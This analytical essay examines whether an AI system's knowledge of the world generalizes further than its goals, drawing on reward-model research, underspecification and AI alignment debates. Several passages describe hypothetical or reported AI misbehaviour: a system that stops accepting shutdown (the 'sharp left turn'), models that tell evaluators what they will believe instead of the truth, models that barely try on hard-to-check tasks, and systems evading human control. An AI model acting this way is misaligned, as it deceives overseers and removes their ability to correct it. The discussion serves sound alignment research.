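The pretraining seed probably matters because the preference data are a small addition to what the network has already learned. The dataset of replies had 44,000 examples, and only half were used to train the reward models. Pretraining shapes how the network represents text, and therefore which features of a response are easiest to use for predicting preferences. Reward models that rely on different features can do equally well on ordinary responses but score unusual ones differently. Larger models did not solve this. With 16 summaries and different pretraining seeds, agreement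 was 44.7 percent at the smallest model size and 40.0 percent at the largest.

The comparison theorems don't explain why the reward models disagree. Comparing responses to the same prompt can't reveal a constant added to all their rewards, but such a constant doesn't change which response is best. Eisenstein and colleagues also removed this ambiguity by adding a term to the training objective. The remaining explanation is that the models were trained on a limited number of noisy labels, for responses unlike those they later scored.

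Averaging the models' scores helped, as expected if their errors are partly independent. The researchers used a larger reward model to compare the top-scoring summary of 64 with an ordinary one. The top-scoring summary won 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model scored the summaries, 87.3 percent when the scores were averaged over five models with the same pretraining, and 90.0 percent when they were averaged over five with different pretraining.

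However, the reward models could agree and still be wrong. After training on an averaged reward, the language model wrote about half of its replies as lists, although only about 8 percent of the replies in the preference data were lists. Summaries became twice as long. All the reward models shared these biases, so comparing them across seeds underestimates how wrong they can be.

### Whether models that predict facts diverge as much

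These differences between seeds would support the residual asymmetry only if models that predict facts differed less. Eisenstein and colleagues come close to testing this in their third task. They trained models on labels for whether one text follows from another, then used them to reward summaries that were faithful to the original article. The largest models were 91.3 percent accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Averaging several models helped little, whether or not their pretraining differed.

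That could mean that factual labels leave less room for disagreement. The researchers suspect instead that the models agreed because they all gave high scores to very short summaries, which contain few errors because they say almost nothing. Training on these rewards did make summaries shorter and remove many of the numbers from them, so the models may have agreed without learning what makes a summary faithful.

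In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found large differences between models that predict facts. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT, all with the same pretraining, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 percent. But it ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

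D'Amour and colleagues called this pattern "underspecification" in 2020 and found it in many other areas, including image recognition, medical imaging and the prediction of patients' health risks. In each case, models that did equally well on ordinary tests behaved differently under new conditions. A network can learn many different rules that fit a limited set of examples, whether the labels describe human preferences or facts.

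The figures don't show which kind of model diverges more. McCoy and colleagues measured accuracy on sentences designed to expose a particular mistake, while Eisenstein and colleagues measured agreement on typical responses. The labels also differed in number and reliability. Readers agree on who visited whom in a sentence, but they often disagree about which summary is better, so 71 percent accuracy on summaries may be close to the best possible.

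A fair test would use the same pretrained networks and the same responses for two groups of models. One group would learn which response people prefer, and the other would learn a fact about the responses, such as which one contains fewer false statements. Both groups would get the same number of labels with the same error rate. Researchers would then measure how quickly agreement among the models in each group falls as the responses become less like the training data. If the preference models diverged more, neither scarce labels nor poor coverage could explain the difference. But preferences might be a more complicated function of the text, so the test should include factual questions of varying difficulty.

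## Arguments from reward ambiguity to how far knowledge and goals generalize

Even if preference models did diverge more than models that predict facts, that would be a finding about reward models. Yudkowsky's conclusion in *AGI Ruin* is about the goals of AI systems. Getting from reward ambiguity to that conclusion takes an argument like this:

1. When reward and dynamics data are equally dense and cover the same states, the reward remains ambiguous.
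2. The same data do not leave the dynamics ambiguous.
3. A learner that has to settle on one of the remaining goals tends to settle on a wrong one.
4. Therefore, an AI system's knowledge of the world generalizes further than its objectives.

### Whether rewards are ambiguous and dynamics are not

Rewards remain ambiguous if the learner sees only complete returns, comparisons between whole episodes, or an expert's behavior, but not if every step has a direct reward label. A defender of the argument could answer that such labels hardly exist outside games and simulators. For most tasks the labels have to come from people, who may label something other than the reward.

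*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines one such mistake, scoring a state by what it will probably lead to. Suppose putting a clean plate in the cabinet earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else earns a reward. A rater who sees the agent holding a clean plate beside the cabinet might also give that state a 1, because success is only a step away. An agent that treats these ratings as rewards does best by holding the plate forever. With γ = 0.9, it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, whereas putting the plate away earns less than 2. The paper proves for a simple example that standard reward learning from such ratings leads to severe misalignment, and finds that even a slight confusion of means with ends can be enough to cause it.

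In the plate example, the rater labels every step, but each label reflects future rewards as well as the present one. The problem is therefore another case of indirect observation and not a lack of density or coverage.

The claim about dynamics also holds only if the learner sees the whole state and the agent tries different actions in it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) points out that an observer who sees only an agent's behavior can't fully determine the agent's model of the world either. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), most world models that learn without task-specific labels pick up correlations instead of causes. It is still unclear whether better data, training objectives or designs would fix this.

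One argument for the claim about dynamics doesn't depend on training data. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is competent at many multi-step goals, its policy contains an accurate model of the dynamics. Such competence therefore requires knowledge of the dynamics, however the agent acquired it, but not any particular goal.

The guarantee is weak for rare events, however. For a transition with a probability of 0.001 and goals of up to 101 steps, the formula allows an error of 0.0045 even for a perfect agent. That is more than four times the probability, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible and still stay within the error bound.

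### Whether the learner settles on a wrong goal

Ambiguity alone doesn't imply a bad outcome. Potential shaping is harmless until the dynamics change, and even then the learner's inductive bias may favor the true reward. The evidence is mixed. The CoinRun agent ran to the wall and ignored the coin, but the rewards that Gleave and colleagues learned from step labels and comparisons still worked after a wall moved.

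Erratic behavior would be a fairly mild failure, because an agent with no stable goal achieves little. The stable preferences that Brown and Young found come closer to supporting the argument. In their agents trained in one stage, the cross shape had the most influence and the color black the least, an ordering unrelated to what a designer might want.

Language models can resolve ambiguity in stranger ways. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in the summer of 2026, researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on harmless facts about a person, such as their favorite soup and composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler's tastes, and after training the model began to identify as Hitler. A thorough safety audit of the data would have found nothing wrong. Evans also said that good behavior might spread from a few examples in the same way, so this kind of inductive bias could also be helpful.

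Ambiguity also affects auditors trying to work out a trained model's goal. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) observes that a model's behavior may not reveal what it is optimizing. This limits only what an auditor can find out, since the model could still have a definite objective, even the intended one.

### Why knowledge might generalize further

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gave an explanation in 2022 that does not depend on counting labels. He compares good reasoning to an "attractor well", a low point that many paths lead into. He argues that systems trained on very different tasks learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because the same simple logic underlies them all. But what a system optimizes for is a "free parameter" of the well, and no similar force pulls it toward what the designers want.

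Soares imagines a team that uses video games and simulations to train an AI system not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. The team also trains it to let certain characters remove it from the game, as practice for being shut down. Both kinds of training appear to work. Soares predicts that once the system can master fields far from its training, it will still avoid wishful thinking, because that is a handicap whatever its goal is. But he expects it to stop accepting shutdown, which would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. He calls this sudden change a "sharp left turn".

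The advantage Soares describes might remain even if every step has both a dynamics label and a reward label. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 tasks for 1,000 steps each. All one million dynamics labels are evidence about the same physical world, but if each task has its own reward function, each function gets only 1,000 labels. The agent then has a thousand times as much evidence about the dynamics as about any one reward function, even though the labels are equally dense. This imbalance disappears if all the rewards express a single objective, such as what a particular person wants, because every reward label is then evidence about that objective. Pessimists tend to doubt that human values are simple enough for this to help much.

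*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire AI in 2026, adds that almost any hard task rewards accurate beliefs, whatever else it rewards. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data would still learn about the world. Even cheating on a well-designed test can take a lot of skill. An error in the training setup may therefore do little damage to a system's general knowledge while giving it a goal that nobody intended.

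Pessimists argue that developers can't be relied on to notice and fix such errors, because their own judgment of how things are going is another imperfect feedback signal. People often can't tell that something went wrong, even in hindsight. Some optimists reply that feedback doesn't have to be safe to maximize, because an agent need not be trying to maximize it. Feedback changes how the agent thinks, and an imperfect signal could still produce good motives. People seem to learn partly from rewards in the brain without making those rewards their only aim. This is a good reply to the assumption that every agent pursues its reward, but it leaves open which motives a given signal will produce. If a developer penalizes a model whenever it is caught lying, the model might become honest, or it might learn something else that prevents only those lies.

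### Objections and replies

One objection is that reward models are easy to learn. Developers often build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model that already represents text well. Training that layer takes much less effort than training the language model did. Judging a result also seems easier than achieving it. For example, checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it.

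The small layer needs little training because it relies on what the language model has already learned, but this reliance can also be a weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' scores differed more when the models' pretraining differed. Comparing the difficulty of judging a result with that of achieving it also gives little evidence about whether rewards or dynamics are easier to learn, because achieving it requires a policy as well as knowledge of the dynamics. Chess is hard to play well, even though the rules for moving the pieces and the rule for winning both fit on a page.

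Optimists add that an agent can handle uncertainty about rewards by assuming the worst and acting cautiously. That works only if the agent can tell when it is uncertain, and it would have no warning of a bias that all its reward models share.

A second objection to the claim that reality corrects beliefs but not goals is that training on preferences corrects errors too. If a model scores the worse of two responses higher, the training algorithm adjusts it, just as it does after a wrong prediction. The usual reply is that the algorithm corrects departures from the labels, and the labels may not match what people want. A rater may prefer a flattering answer to a true one, and people's stated preferences often conflict with their choices and with how they feel afterward. Optimists answer that these conflicts mostly concern borderline cases, and that people would reliably reject a catastrophic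 plan if they understood it. The objection seems right if the labels are as good as the data that correct predictions, but people still disagree about whether raters can provide such labels for plans they don't fully understand.

A system may also be able to learn human values without reward labels. A language model learns a lot about what people value from ordinary text, so training may only need to direct it toward something it already understands. This would explain why a few thousand examples of human feedback can make a large difference to a model that needed billions of words to learn language. But knowing what people value doesn't make a system pursue it. A small set of examples might instead direct the system toward a closely related concept, such as what raters approve of, because the choice of goal depends more on inductive bias when less data is used to select it.

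Evidence from current models is harder to interpret. *Alignment will happen by default*, from late 2025, argues that models' written reasoning is mostly honest and that Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus is strongly aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher takes a similar view of most current language models but still considers alignment a hard, unsolved problem. Pessimists point out that known failures have often been easy to spot because the models wrote down their bad reasoning, and that future failures may not be as easy to spot.

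Others doubt that current models are so well aligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 seemed much less aligned in use than Anthropic's descriptions suggested, and that AI models barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check. Soares had said that good answers to moral questions would be weak evidence either way. That is consistent with his theory, but it also means much of the evidence available before a sharp left turn could not count against the theory.

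### Three gaps that more labels may not close

Much of the case for Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on problems that are easy to confuse with reward ambiguity. The table compares them.

| Problem | If reward and dynamics labels are equally dense and cover the same states |
|---|---|
| Several reward functions fit the data | Disappears if the labels are direct |
| The reward signal differs from the intended objective | Remains |
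| The agent's effective objective differs from its training reward | Can remain in situations that training left out |
| Prediction errors keep arriving after training, but reward labels do not | Disappears if reward labels also keep arriving and training continues |

The strongest arguments concern flawed reward signals and agents that learn a different goal from the one their training rewarded. Both problems can occur even when the reward function is known exactly.

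*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) illustrates a flawed signal with a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose that one moment in 10,000 involves a hazard. On ordinary roads, model A predicts human driving slightly better than model B, with an average loss 0.001 lower. At a hazard, B correctly predicts that the driver will swerve, while A gives equal odds to swerving and hitting the hazard, which raises A's loss by about 0.69. Averaged over all driving, A's better predictions on ordinary roads lower its loss by about 0.001, while its errors at hazards raise it by only 0.00007. A therefore gets the better score although it is far more dangerous, and more driving data would only confirm this ranking.

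Their remedy is to specify many separate requirements, each with its own test situations and acceptable level of error, so that better performance on ordinary roads can't make up for failures at hazards. Developers then check the model on requirements it did not train on. Suppose they want to estimate how much worse it does on those, with 95 percent confidence and to within 0.1 on a scale where the worst possible score is 1. The simplest method that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyze would use 3,506 new requirements with ten examples each, and the same number of examples from the training requirements. Even then, the test can't detect anything important that the whole collection leaves out.

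*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the more pessimistic claim that an agent with the intended goal may not get the highest reward in training. If graders reward flattery, an agent that wants to help them will sometimes score lower than one that wants to please them. The wrong goal would then fit the data better than the intended one. Ambiguity would be an improvement, because the intended goal would still be among the candidates.

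Dynamics models can also learn from faulty data. If a wind gauge jams, a model trained on its readings will always predict no wind. But wind also affects temperature, waves and trees, so other measurements can expose the error. There are fewer independent ways to check what people want, and most of them rely on human judgment, which may be wrong in the same way each time.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the gap between training reward and effective objective can persist even with perfect feedback. One of their examples is an AI system that reads weather measurements and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which its developers can't observe. The developers want it to report what it believes. Suppose their feedback in training is always correct. An honest system gets the full reward,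 but so does one that works out what the evaluators would believe and tells them that. The two systems give different answers only when the evaluators would be wrong, which never happens in training. A training method that uses only behavior, and doesn't favor one capable agent over another, can't guarantee an honest system.

This theorem is more relevant to Yudkowsky's conclusion than the theorems about inferring reward functions, because it concerns what the trained system does. But it shows only that a dishonest system is possible, not how likely one is. It also applies only to agents that act optimally under every change to their environment, so it assumes that their knowledge generalizes and can't be evidence that it does.

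Better observations can narrow the gap. Astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Similarly, developers who become able to check a system's answers can give accurate feedback in cases where they would previously have been mistaken. Some cases are much harder to check. *Giving AIs safe motivations* identifies the central difficulty as the lack of a direct and safe test of whether an advanced system has the right motives, since developers can't safely give a system a real opportunity to seize power to see what it does.

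*Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026) suggests including decisions of this kind in training anyway, such as whether to evade human control or how to run the world if given the chance. It warns that this could backfire if the training amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. A dynamics model would also lack data on real situations of this kind, so its predictions about them would depend on inductive bias.

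### Feedback after training

An AI system can still learn from its mistakes about the world after training ends. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* imagines a model that has learned from a quirk in its data to expect the answers to logarithm problems to start with a 2. If the model uses such an answer to simulate a suspension bridge, the results will be inconsistent or the program will fail, and the model can trace the error. But if a model trained to be nice has also learned to want people to depend on it, no failed calculation will reveal that this desire is a mistake. The model can judge the desire only by its other desires, and might decide to keep it, drop it, or give up being nice.

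This difference in supervision could become very large if systems learn on their own for long periods. Humans have much the same brains as they did 100,000 years ago, but they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone outside the species training them. A system that learned this way would form new concepts and discover options that its training never covered. Optimists expect a robust desire to be helpful would still guide it. Pessimists question whether training can produce a desire that robust, and in 2025 some argued that the behavior of language models couldn't settle the question because the models did not yet learn in this open-ended way.

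More reward labels might not be enough for a system that controls what it learns from. Such a system has a reason to correct its predictions whatever its goal, because accurate predictions help it achieve that goal. It has no similar reason to let a reward label change the goal, unless it already aims to have the goal its trainers intended.
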